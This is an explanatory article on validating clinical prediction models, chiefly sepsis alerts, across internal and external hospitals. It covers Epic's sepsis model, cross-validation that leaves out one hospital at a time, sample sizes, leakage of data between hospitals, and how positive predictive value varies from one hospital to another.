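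Moving to a new hospital accounts for only some of that gap. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. The fall from Epic's range to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of definition, and the two effects can't be separated using the published figures. Separating them would require scoring Epic's development hospitals and Michigan with the same definition.

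In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) looked for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. They combined each tool's AUROCs using a model that allows the true AUROC to differ between sites.

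| Epic tool | Epic's figure | Combined outside AUROC | Lowest and highest outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The sepsis figure rests on three studies with 922,754 admissions at what Patel and colleagues count as 11 sites. Even the best score was below Epic's range. But nine of the sites are hospitals in one network, and the other two are the University of Michigan, counted once in each of two studies, so the patients came from only two health systems.

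For the deterioration tool, the outside average nearly equals Epic's own figure. A hospital relying on that average would expect a score of about 0.8, but scores at seven hospitals in one study ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Some of the lowest figures in the table come from unusual patient groups. The 0.63 is from 500 people with COVID-19, and the 0.51 for readmission is from 467 people receiving antibiotics by drip outside hospital.

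An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models and that the current sepsis model can adapt to each hospital, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The newer model scored better, between 0.82 and 0.92, in the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested it. The reply is fair for what hospitals can buy today, but it doesn't explain the gap for version 1, because Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 was also for version 1. Dutta and colleagues describe version 2 as a model trained locally, so a good score at a hospital that trained it on its own records is an internal result.

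Other tests of version 1 gave a wider range of AUROCs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

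### Why one pair of hospitals can mislead

Many researchers have data from only two hospitals and may test a model in only one direction. A study of dialysis shows why it helps to test in both. Continuous renal replacement therapy (CRRT) is a slow form of dialysis for patients too ill for the ordinary kind, and about half of the adults who start it die. In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) built models to predict from earlier records which patients would benefit. They counted patients as benefiting if their kidneys recovered or they could move to ordinary dialysis, and as not benefiting if they died or moved to comfort care.

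A model trained on 1,268 treatment sessions at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had an AUROC of 0.835 on 425 held-back sessions there and 0.633 on 1,788 sessions at Cedars-Sinai, another Los Angeles hospital. A model trained at Cedars-Sinai did well there and worse at UCLA, so the drop came from moving a model between hospitals. Without the second model, someone could have concluded that Cedars-Sinai's patients are harder to predict. The two hospitals recorded different data. UCLA had more laboratory results, and when a model needed a measurement that the other hospital lacked, the researchers filled in the average from the training data.

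How much a model's performance drops between two hospitals also depends on what it predicts. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) describes nine models, trained separately for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of three German hospitals. The hospitals used them in daily care in the first half of 2021. At discharge, the models had an average AUROC of 0.948 on past records and 0.942 in live use, so testing on a hospital's own past records predicted live performance there very well.

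The hospitals' systems had logged every request for a prediction, so the team could feed one hospital's live requests to the models trained at the other two without installing those models there. The average AUROC fell to 0.863. The delirium model from the heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen lost 3.2 points on patients from Marienhospital in Stuttgart, while the centre's kidney model lost 20.5 points on patients from the same hospital. If the team had tested only delirium, they might have concluded that models transfer well between the two hospitals.

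Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, which makes the software, and the paper argues for the company's approach of training a separate model at each hospital. The comparison is still informative because all nine models share one design and process records the same way, which removes some of the usual reasons for a performance gap between hospitals. A model applied to differently formatted records might lose more performance.

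The choice of outside hospital matters just as much. At the shortest prediction horizon in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, three types of neural network had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91 at one external site and 0.96 at the other, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. A team with access only to the Boston data would have reported an external AUROC of 0.96 and missed the lower performance at the other site.

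### When the home result is missing

A good external or pooled result can also hide a poor one at a hospital whose data were used in development. For example, Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme with the X-ray network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data, setting the alert threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set. The network raised false alarms on 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled set, but on 77% of those in the NIH set.

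| Test images | Sensitivity | False alarms among images without pneumonia | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pooled | 95% | 29% | 27.9% |
| Mount Sinai | 95% | 55% | 49.1% |
| NIH | 95% | 77% | 1.5% |

A radiologist relying on the pooled result would expect to check about four flagged images to find one case of pneumonia, but at NIH they would have to check about 67. NIH was a development hospital and supplied most of the images, so its staff would have had good reason to think the 0.931 applied to them.

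The CRRT researchers also trained a model on data from both Los Angeles hospitals. Its overall AUROC was 0.848, slightly above the 0.835 of the model trained only at UCLA, but its AUROC was 0.770 on UCLA's CRRT patients and 0.796 on Cedars-Sinai's. The overall figure was higher because the test set also included UCLA patients who had never had CRRT, all of whom the researchers had labelled as patients who should not start it.

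These results suggest that UCLA might lose accuracy by switching from its own model to the combined one, even though the combined model has the better headline result. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and the two groups of UCLA test patients were not identical. The combined model also used only the 556 measurements that all the groups of patients had in common, while the UCLA model had 2,302 available. Zamanzadeh and colleagues say that a local model may be as good as a general one or better, provided the hospital uses it only on the kind of patients it was trained on.

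CDAN, the adaptation method that lost accuracy in Boston while gaining a little in Amsterdam, is a similar case. All three are research models that no hospital was using on patients. Readers can see the losses only because the researchers reported each hospital separately. A paper that gives only one external or pooled score omits the separate score that would show a loss at the internal hospital, so we can't estimate from published cases how common the problem is.

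### Models that held up elsewhere

Some models do well at new hospitals. Duke's sepsis model had AUROCs above 0.9 at all four of Summa Health's emergency departments. The best and worst differed by 0.054, compared with 0.18 across 11 sites for the first Epic model. Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity), which ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. So although the model ranked patients very well, most of its alerts would be false at many thresholds, because sepsis is rare among emergency department patients.

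This external result has no comparable result from Duke, because Duke's 0.88 came from a different kind of patient. If the model had scored 0.97 on Duke's own emergency patients from 2020 and 2021, the years of the Summa data, it would have lost some accuracy in Ohio. If it had scored 0.85 on them, the problem would be at Duke, and a test in Ohio wouldn't reveal it.

A recent study of delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in older inpatients, reported results from both settings. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) had described a model built at Mount Sinai Hospital, partly from clinicians' notes. The recent study, in *JAMA Network Open*, ran the model live, without retraining, at Mount Sinai Morningside. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results for 33,095 admissions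 outside intensive care. The AUROC was 0.94 at the original hospital and 0.91 at Morningside, but a larger share of alerts were correct at Morningside (25.9% against 19.4%).

The two hospitals belong to the same health system, which may have made the model easier to transfer. The performance of a different delirium model, for older patients in intensive care, fell from about 0.85 on internal data to between 0.74 and 0.78 on external data, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care*.

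*AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of models for surgical hypothermia, a drop in body temperature below 36 °C during an operation. The review pooled 28 studies with 60,796 patients. The average c statistic was 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation, which gives a rough idea of the average loss for this condition. The two averages may not cover the same models, since developers often test a model only internally, so some of the difference could come from which models were tested externally. Most of the models were built from a single hospital's past records, and almost none of the studies checked calibration.

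### What past records cannot settle

Nearly all of these comparisons use records of patients whose care was already over. A model can score well on such records at every hospital and still be of little use, because the records reflect what clinicians already suspected. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders can raise the model's score. When Michigan researchers restricted the first Epic model to data collected before patients with sepsis had tests or treatment, it did no better than a coin toss, according to *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024). Doctors everywhere order tests when they suspect sepsis, so this flaw could raise the score at both internal and external sites, and reporting the two results together wouldn't expose it.

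Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube. A network that learned to detect tubes could score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but it might miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube.

Results also depend on when researchers score the patients. The German models averaged 0.942 at discharge, when most of the information about a patient was available, but only 0.831 at the end of the first day, when staff would have more time to prevent harm. Past records can also differ from the live data feed. The German models' average barely changed between the two, but the delirium model at Medius Klinik Nürtingen, scored at the end of the admission day, fell from 0.853 on past records to 0.809 on live data.

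A high AUROC also does not establish that patients benefit. At Morningside, the monthly share of patients in whom staff detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6% after the model went live, but Yesil notes that the study did not demonstrate shorter stays or fewer complications. The live AUROC may also be somewhat inflated. If nurses checked flagged patients more carefully, they would find more delirium in those patients.

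Published results also cover only some of the tests that hospitals have run. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, and that their review could have added to this bias by excluding conference abstracts and studies without an AUROC. Both would make the combined figures too high, so the true average for the first Epic sepsis model could be below 0.65. Bias in the other direction is also possible, because hospitals have more reason to investigate an alert their staff already distrust, and journal editors may be more interested in the failure of a widely used product than in its success. The review also excluded preprints, and none of its 11 site results for the sepsis model comes near the 0.83 at the top of the wider range.

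## Choosing the hospitals and building the test sets

Most of the published tests described so far took place wherever researchers had records. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that most external validations use data that already exist or are easy to collect locally. A health system deciding whether to adopt an alert should instead start by listing the hospitals where it expects to run the model over the model's planned life, with the number of patients at each, and only then look for data.

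The list below is for a hypothetical network that wants to build a sepsis alert. The sepsis rates are the ones Dutta and colleagues found at the three kinds of hospital in Mass General Brigham.

| Hospital | Type | Encounters a year | Sepsis rate | Sepsis cases a year | Alert starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Academic | 60,000 | 3.9% | 2,340 | Year 1 |
| B | Academic | 45,000 | 3.9% | 1,755 | Year 1 |
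| C | Community | 40,000 | 2.3% | 920 | Year 1 |
| D | Community | 25,000 | 2.3% | 575 | Year 2 |
| E | Critical access | 6,000 | 0.9% | 54 | Year 2 |
| F | Community | 30,000 | 2.3% | 690 | Year 3 |

The network doesn't own F yet but expects to buy it, so F belongs on the list. The network should also write down which patients the model will score (everyone who comes to the emergency department, or only those admitted), when in their stay it will score them, and what staff will do when the alert fires. These details determine which records make a fair test. For example, Riley and colleagues say that evaluators should test a model meant for use before surgery only with information available before surgery.

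### Valid for a stated hospital

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues named this approach in *Targeted validation* (2022). It means estimating how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. On this view, a model can be called valid only for the populations and settings where it has been tested.

Sperrin and colleagues give the example of T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers used data from a Manchester hospital. If only that hospital will use the model, the right test is on a representative sample of its own patients, and results from elsewhere add little. If a London hospital wants to use it, someone has to test it on London patients, even though the model hasn't changed. A national roll-out would call for tests at many British hospitals, and similar results across them would give some confidence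 about untested hospitals. Researchers have also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand. Sperrin and colleagues consider those results weak evidence for Britain but very valuable for anyone planning to use the model in those two countries.

Suppose hospital F has only three months of usable records, so the network tests the model at D, another community hospital. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between D's patients and F's a *validation gap* and recommend describing it. Evaluators can compare the hospitals' admission criteria and case mix. With enough data, they can also fit a *membership model*, which predicts from a patient's record which of the two hospitals the patient came from. If it does little better than guessing, the two groups' records are similar. Otherwise, the variables it relies on show how they differ. Some gap in time always remains, because a hospital uses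 a model after testing it.

### When a model will stay in one place

Some researchers think medicine demands outside tests too often. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) imagine a hospital A that builds a model to flag patients at high risk of catching a contagious diarrhoeal infection. A prospective study there shows that the model helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural partner, hospital B, adopts the model and gets poor results because it lacks A's programme for controlling antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for A to stop using the model. They argue that the demand for universal models often leads to mediocre performance at many hospitals instead of strong performance at one. They add that journals want universal models because their readers are diverse, and vendors want them because they prefer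 not to tailor a product to each customer.

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, expects a model based purely on biology to work everywhere, but not one that depends on how hospitals operate, such as a model that predicts readmission, sepsis or mortality (Stanford HAI, *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable*, 2022). He would have hospitals share "recipes", the steps for training and evaluating a model, so that each can build its own. Some evidence from intensive care supports him. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, simpler models trained only on local data often outperformed more complex ones trained elsewhere.

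The argument is right about hospital A's decision, but Shah's distinction is hard to apply. A chest X-ray looks like pure biology, yet Zech and colleagues' networks could identify from it which hospital had taken it. Duke's sepsis model is operational under his distinction, and it ranked patients very well in Ohio. An outside test can also expose a shortcut that would later fail at home, such as recognising the make of an X-ray machine, which works only until the hospital replaces its machines. Futoma and colleagues accept part of this. They want hospital A to understand why its model works, so that it knows to update the model if the antibiotic programme ends, and they require every model to work on later patients at its own hospital. They also say that only data from the relevant target populations can show whether a model works at a new institution.

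So the dispute is mainly about models that will stay where they were built. Lee, In and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, propose that tests of models that predict lung problems around surgery should match the intended scope of use. A model for one institution needs internal validation, then a test on later local patients, then a silent trial in which it scores live patients without affecting their care. Tests at other institutions become particularly important when someone intends to use the model there.

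Few studies test a model at another institution. Of the 59 publications Lee and colleagues reviewed, nine did. The AUROC fell modestly in some of these and stayed level or rose in others, so the reviewers do not give a typical loss. A review of diabetes models, *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, found that 11 of 47 studies used an independent group of patients.

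Applied to the sepsis alert, the rule gives the following requirements.

| Planned use | Test at internal sites | Test at external sites |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital builds the model and only that hospital will use it | Yes | Optional, but useful for finding shortcuts |
| One hospital buys a finished model and doesn't tune it | The developer's job | Yes, at the buying hospital |
| Each hospital tunes and uses its own version | Yes, each version at its own hospital | Only if a version will move |
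| One version serves development hospitals and others | Yes | Yes |
| The developer will offer the model to hospitals not yet named | Yes | Yes, at several hospitals of each kind |

A network that builds its alert from the records of A, B and C and runs the same version everywhere is in the fourth row and needs a joint evaluation. Some researchers would go further than Futoma and colleagues and replace external validation with repeated local tests, but a network choosing its first version still has to decide what to test before anyone switches it on.

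### Holding back patients and hospitals

A joint evaluation needs unseen patients from both internal and external hospitals. At each internal hospital, the network should hold back the most recent patients, for example those from the last 12 months, because they most resemble the patients the alert will score. A random sample from the development years would be an easier test, since those patients had the same laboratory machines, staff habits and flu seasons as the training patients. The network should also hold back whole hospitals to serve as external sites, and the developers should see no records from them until the model is final.

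The network could therefore train on patients from A, B and C between 2022 and 2024, and test on the 2025 patients from A to E. Testing on the same 12 months everywhere avoids confusing differences between hospitals with changes over time, and a full year includes every season. The rules for including patients and the definition of sepsis should also be the same everywhere. Otherwise the hospitals' results could not be compared, as happened with Duke's and Summa's.

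*Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* uses this kind of split for models that identify patients whose electronic records are reasonably complete. The researchers trained the models on 5,462 adults from a Florida network, using records from 2015 to 2019, and tested them on 3,364 adults from the same network, using records from 2020 to 2023. They then applied the models, without recalibration, to 14,567 adults in a separate network.

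The network should record which hospitals are internal and which are external before anyone calculates a score. There are ten ways to choose two external hospitals out of five, and the choice that gives the best score may do so by luck. Nevin (2018) makes this case for *PLOS Medicine* in *Advancing the beneficial use of machine learning in health care and medicine*. A plan written in advance shows readers that the researchers based the split on the model's purpose, not on its results.

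### Rotating the hospital left out

Holding back D and E deprives the model of their data, and the result depends on which hospitals the network happened to choose. *Internal-external cross-validation* reduces both problems by giving every hospital a turn:

1. Set one hospital aside.
2. Develop a model on all the others, repeating every step, including the choice of variables and settings.
3. Score the model at the hospital set aside.
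4. Repeat until each hospital has been left out once.
5. Combine the scores, then develop the final model on the records of all the hospitals.

Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, compared eight ways of building a model, leaving out each of 225 English general practices in turn. Their data covered 871,687 people aged 55 or over, of whom 43,987 developed heart failure.

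One of the simpler models used eight predictors and had an average c statistic of 0.808 across all practices, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.804 to 0.812 for that average. A practice considering the model needs the *prediction interval*, the range in which its c statistic at a new practice should fall 95% of the time, which was 0.756 to 0.852.

Takada and colleagues pooled the scores on the logit scale, ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), where 0.808 becomes 1.437. The two intervals differ so much because the standard error of the average was 0.012, while the standard deviation between practices, τ, was 0.156.

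confidence interval: 1.437 ± 1.96 × 0.012

prediction interval: 1.437 ± 1.97 × √(0.156² + 0.012²)

Converting the ends back gives the published figures. Adding more practices would shrink the 0.012 towards zero but leave the 0.156 about the same, because practices really differ.

Calibration varied even more. On average, the number of heart failure cases was 95% of the number predicted, but the prediction interval ran from 64% to 141%. A more flexible version with 66 coefficients had a slightly lower c statistic (0.806) and wider prediction intervals for both measures.

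### A layout for five hospitals

Each round of the rotation can also produce an internal score. The network holds back the 2025 patients at all five of its hospitals, develops each model on earlier patients from four hospitals, and scores it separately on each hospital's 2025 patients. The AUROCs below are invented, and the external scores are in bold.

| Hospital left out of development | Score at A | Score at B | Score at C | Score at D | Score at E |
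|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.78** | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.83 | **0.81** | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.84 | **0.79** | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | **0.85** | 0.82 |
| E | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 | **0.74** |

Each row is a joint evaluation of one fixed model, but reading only along the rows can mislead. The model developed without D scored 0.85 there, above its 0.82 average at the other four hospitals, because D's patients are easier to rank. Models developed with D's earlier data scored 0.86 on the same patients, so the model lost 0.01 by not having seen the hospital before. At C, comparing along the row suggests a loss of about 0.045, but comparing down the column shows a loss of 0.01. The loss at A is about 0.05 by either comparison, and with 2,340 cases there, it is unlikely to be chance.

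Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, used a similar layout to predict death within 14 days for patients from the five largest countries in an international stroke trial, by number of patients. They left out each country in turn, split the patients from the other four into five parts, and trained on four parts at a time. Every model therefore had an internal score from the fifth part and an external score from the country left out.

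The AUROC was on average 0.012 lower in the country left out, with a confidence interval from 0.051 lower to 0.028 higher, so there may have been no average loss. But performance in a new country was harder to predict. For a model trained on 5,000 patients, Alpers and Westphal estimated an AUROC of 0.78 (interval 0.73 to 0.83) in countries in the training data and 0.77 (0.67 to 0.88) in a new country.

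Five hospitals are too few to measure well how much scores vary between hospitals. De Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021) warn in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* that no current method reliably estimates differences between sites from fewer than ten sites. The five external scores in the invented table average 0.79, and a rough prediction interval for a sixth hospital runs from 0.65 to 0.93, which covers almost everything from poor to excellent performance.

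The rotation also tests a method of building models rather than the model the network will use. The final model learns from all five hospitals, so none of them is external to it. The network can treat the rotation's results as a forecast of how the final model will perform at a new hospital, then test that model at F before switching it on there. The network can calculate the model's internal score from the 2025 patients at A to E, provided the developers haven't trained the model on them.

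### How many cases each hospital needs

The number of patients with the condition usually limits precision more than the total number of patients. When only a small fraction of patients have the condition, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.80 is about 0.27 divided by the square root of the number who have it. The table shows the 95% interval an evaluator would get at one hospital with the University of Michigan's sepsis rate, 4.1%.

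| Sepsis cases | Encounters needed | If the AUROC is 0.80 | If the sensitivity is 60% | If observed cases equal predicted cases (ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 610 | 0.69–0.91 | 41–79% | 0.68–1.47 |
| 100 | 2,440 | 0.75–0.85 | 50–70% | 0.83–1.21 |
| 200 | 4,880 | 0.76–0.84 | 53–67% | 0.87–1.15 |
| 400 | 9,760 | 0.77–0.83 | 55–65% | 0.91–1.10 |

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. That may be enough to evaluate a model at one hospital, but comparing two hospitals takes more patients because both scores are uncertain. With 100 cases at each hospital, the margin of error on the difference in AUROC is about ±0.075, so evaluators could easily miss a real drop of 0.05. Cutting the margin to ±0.05 takes about 220 cases at each hospital, which is about 5,400 encounters at Michigan's sepsis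 rate but more than 24,000 at a critical access hospital where 0.9% of encounters involve sepsis.

Hospital E's external score of 0.74 in the invented table is based on 54 cases and has an interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.82. The hospital would need about four years to reach 220 cases, and by then its oldest records might describe outdated care. The network could instead use two or three years of records from E, or group E with similar small hospitals elsewhere. If it groups them, it should calculate the AUROC within each hospital and average the results, because ranking all patients together can inflate the score, as it did with the pneumonia X-rays.

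Some published results come from test sets with very few cases. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* describes a model whose validation AUROC of 0.888 was based on four infections. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, and the formula is unreliable with only four cases.

### Which hospitals can stand for the rest

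These requirements push evaluators towards large academic centres, where cases are plentiful and research staff can extract the records. A network can guard against this by choosing from its list of hospitals at least one external site for each kind of hospital where the alert will run but that it hasn't learned from. In the fixed split, D represents the community hospitals and E the critical access ones. If the network dropped E because its interval was too wide, it would have no evidence about critical access hospitals, the kind least like A and B.

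Counting sites can give a false sense of variety. The first Epic sepsis model had 11 sites, for example, but they came from two health systems. A large dataset can also leave out part of the target population. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a research cohort that recruited only people aged 40 to 69, which leaves a model's accuracy for people of other ages uncertain.

An external site that closely resembles the internal ones gives an easy test. *Risk prediction in people with acute myocardial infarction in England* describes models developed on one database of general practice records and tested on another. The AUROC for death within a year was 0.802 on the first and 0.800 on the second. This is good evidence that the models would perform similarly in other English practices, but little evidence of how they would perform in a hospital clinic or another country. Riley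 and colleagues call performance in similar settings *reproducibility* and performance in different settings *transportability*. They recommend that researchers measure how closely the two datasets are related and state which kind they are testing. Evaluators can also sort individual patients by how closely they resemble the development data, which helps to explain a gap in performance between sites but doesn't replace a test at a different hospital.

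### Keeping outside hospitals out of development

A hospital can become an internal site without anyone intending it, most often when developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team tries 40 settings, keeps the one that scores best at D, and reports D as the external site. If D has 100 sepsis cases and all 40 versions are equally good, chance alone could make the winner's score up to about 0.06 too high. The actual error would be smaller because all the versions would be ranking the same patients, but the score would still be too high. In the rotation, developers should choose settings using only the hospitals still in the training set, as Alpers and Westphal did within their four remaining countries.

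Choosing an alert threshold is also tuning. Wong and colleagues set it separately at each site to reach the same sensitivity, which makes false alerts easier to compare but requires knowing which local patients had sepsis. A hospital that turns on the alert without such data will use the developers' threshold, so evaluators should report results at that threshold first.

Data preparation can also leak information from the outside hospital into the model. Developers often replace a missing lactate result with the average. If they calculate that average over all five hospitals before leaving one out, that hospital's data has influenced the model. Scaling each hospital's measurements to its own average is a bigger intervention because it requires a batch of records from the new hospital before the model can score anyone. This is a form of domain adaptation, and evaluators should report it as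 one.

*Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of patients with septic shock, is an example of good practice. The researchers fitted the preparation steps and set the threshold on training data from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, then applied both unchanged to a separate intensive-care database. They did not retrain or recalibrate the model, choose new variables or change any settings before the external test.

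Individual patients can also end up in both the training and test sets. A patient with four stays should not have three in the training set and one in the test set, because a flexible model may recognise the person's unusual history. Hospitals in one network also transfer patients to each other, so someone who started at E and finished at A could appear in both sets. The safest rule is to assign each patient to one side of the split. This makes the test on later patients less realistic, because real hospitals see people again and a model can legitimately use their histories. Evaluators can report that test's score with and without returning patients.

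### When outside records cannot be moved

Privacy rules or commercial interests often prevent an outside hospital from sharing its records, but the developers can send the model there instead. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports tests of programs that outline brain tumours on scans, using data held at 32 institutions in several countries. The programs worked well on average, but the worst cases showed failures specific to particular data. An overall average can hide such failures, so each site should return its own results.

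For a sepsis alert, such a test could work like this:

1. The developers package the fixed model with its data preparation steps, its threshold and a few artificial patients whose correct scores they know.
2. The hospital scores the artificial patients to check the installation. A wrong unit for lactate would show up here.
3. The hospital runs the model on its own test patients and compares the scores with their outcomes.
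4. It returns only counts, such as the number of patients with and without sepsis in each of 100 score bands.

The developers can calculate the AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration from those counts, although a small hospital may have to merge bands that contain only a few patients. Hospitals that already store records in a shared format have much less work to do. Lee and colleagues recommend one such format, the OMOP Common Data Model, because hospitals can introduce new differences if each rebuilds the variables in its own way.

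If the outside hospital can't run the model, it may still be able to share a table of summary statistics. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) proposed a way to estimate a model's external performance from such a table. The method weights the internal patients so that, as a group, they match the outside hospital's table, and then scores the model on the weighted group.

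Suppose 40% of the internal sepsis cases are over 75, and the alert detects 50% of those cases and 70% of the younger ones. Its internal sensitivity is 62%. If 70% of the outside hospital's cases are over 75, each older internal case gets a weight of 1.75 and each younger one a weight of 0.5. The estimated sensitivity at the outside hospital is then 56%.

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, tested the method on five US databases of insurance claims and health records. They predicted five outcomes, such as fractures and seizures, in people taking medication for depression. They also ran the models on the external databases to compare each estimate with the true result. For most models that used age, sex and 84 items of medical history, the estimate was closer to the true external AUROC than the internal AUROC was.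 For models that used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away. Estimates of the Brier score were very accurate for both kinds of model.

The method mainly requires that the table capture most of the differences between the two groups of patients and that the internal data include every kind of patient found outside. In one of the five databases, 97% of patients were in the oldest age group, and in another fewer than 1% were. Estimating performance in the first from the second means giving enormous weights to a few old patients. The software checks for such cases and can withhold an estimate. However, if the outside hospital treats sepsis earlier, a patient with the same record has a different risk there, and a table of ages and diagnoses may not show it. El-Hay and colleagues recommend the method for ruling out weak models early, but they expect that a real external test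 will eventually be unavoidable. A joint evaluation should label the method's figure "estimated".

### Language models with no development hospital

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, is trained mostly on public text and may have no development hospital. Every hospital is then an external site for the original model, but adapting the model can make a hospital internal. For example, a team might write ten versions of the instructions for flagging possible sepsis in nurses' notes and keep the one that works best on 500 notes from hospital A. This is tuning, so A becomes an internal site for the resulting tool.

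The network therefore needs to test the whole tool, including the version of the language model, the instructions, any reference documents the model receives and the alert threshold. As before, it can test the tool on later notes from A and on notes from hospitals whose records nobody used while writing the instructions. If the supplier replaces the language model with a newer version, the network has a different tool and needs new results from both A and the other hospitals.

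Public test material is less reliable because published case reports and exam questions may have been in the model's training text, and suppliers rarely list everything they used. A good score could therefore partly reflect memorization. Recent notes that have never left a hospital make a safer test, provided the hospital runs the model in a way that keeps them private.

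## Measuring performance hospital by hospital

Once a network has its test sets, it has to evaluate the model separately at each hospital, because the same product's results can differ widely between them. Wong and colleagues studied version 2 of Epic's sepsis model across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, covering two to 17 months after each system switched it on. They used the same definition of sepsis throughout and set each system's threshold on the model's 0-to-100 score to catch 60% of cases.

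| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Patients flagged per 100 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
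| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

At the published rates, a nurse at Michigan would get an alert for 19 of every 100 patients, and two or three of those 19 would have sepsis. A nurse at MetroHealth would get an alert for five of every 100 patients, and one of the five would have sepsis. The time available to act also varies. At Emory, half of the correct alerts came less than two hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

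Epic's own validation at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Michigan's AUROC was just below that range, and those at Emory and MetroHealth were well above it. But each health system had tuned the model on its own past records before switching it on, so these are internal results for four different versions. Wong and colleagues say they don't know how the untuned model would have performed.

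*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates the untuned model at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 over 31,951 hospital stays. Tufts used a different test for organ failure, so comparing its result with the other four doesn't show how much tuning helps.

### Why the same alert is right more often at some hospitals

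The formula for positive predictive value compares correct alerts with all alerts. Comparing them with false alerts instead separates the effect of the alert from the effect of the hospital. If p is the share of patients with sepsis:

correct alerts ÷ false alerts = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)] × [p ÷ (1 − p)]

The first bracket measures how strongly an alert points to sepsis. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, it is 6. The second bracket is the odds that a patient has sepsis before anyone looks at the alert. Using the highest and lowest sepsis rates in the study, 1,000 patients would produce these results:

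| | 7.1% have sepsis | 2.2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 71 | 22 |
| Correct alerts | 43 | 13 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 31% | 12% |

Staff at the first hospital would check about three patients to find one with sepsis, and staff at the second would check more than eight, although the model performs identically at both.

Both brackets varied across the real sites. The first was about 3.5 at Michigan, 5 in Oregon, 10 at Emory and 15 at MetroHealth. Oregon's alerts were correct more often than MetroHealth's only because sepsis was more common in Oregon.

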